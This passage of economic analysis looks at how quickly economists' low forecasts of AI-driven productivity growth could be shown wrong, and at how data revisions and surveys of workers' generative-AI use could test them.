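In the late 1990s, growth was about 1.3 points higher than the panel had forecast. By this formula, a gap of that size would take about five years to detect, which is close to how long the panel took to react. Data revisions would lengthen detection times, while a tendency for bad years to follow good ones would shorten them. In either case, two or three years without a visible effect are strong evidence against a three-point rise in growth but almost no evidence against a half-point rise.

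Finding out late that growth is half a point faster usually does a central bank little harm, but a government planning for large job losses needs earlier warning because retraining programmes and changes to unemployment insurance take years to set up. A conditional forecast is more useful for such planning than a single number because it estimates what would happen in a case that economists consider unlikely but possible. The economists' range for growth under rapid AI progress is wide, with a median 10th percentile of 1.2% and a median 90th percentile of 5.5%.

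If later releases raise the productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 by a point or more, as happened with 1996, the people who distrust the official statistics will have been right. The case for waiting will be stronger if the figures barely change or fall. If growth over the next several years stays well above the panel's 1.8%, the forecasts will have been too low, as they were in the 1990s.

The conditional forecasts are harder to check. Only one scenario will happen, so the forecasts for the other two cannot be scored. The range for rapid progress is also so wide that growth of either 2% or 5% would be consistent with it. If AI reaches the rapid scenario and growth averages more than 5.5% up to 2030, the typical economist will have underestimated its effects.

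The economists are cautious mainly because they expect firms to adopt new technology slowly. They forecast that workers will use generative AI for about 10% of their hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. Surveys can be used to test this forecast years before productivity figures settle. If AI becomes very capable while its use stays near 10%, slow adoption will explain the small effects on productivity. If use passes 24% and productivity still grows by 2%, slow adoption can't be the whole reason. AI may be saving less work than its users think, or the statistics may not include all the gains.
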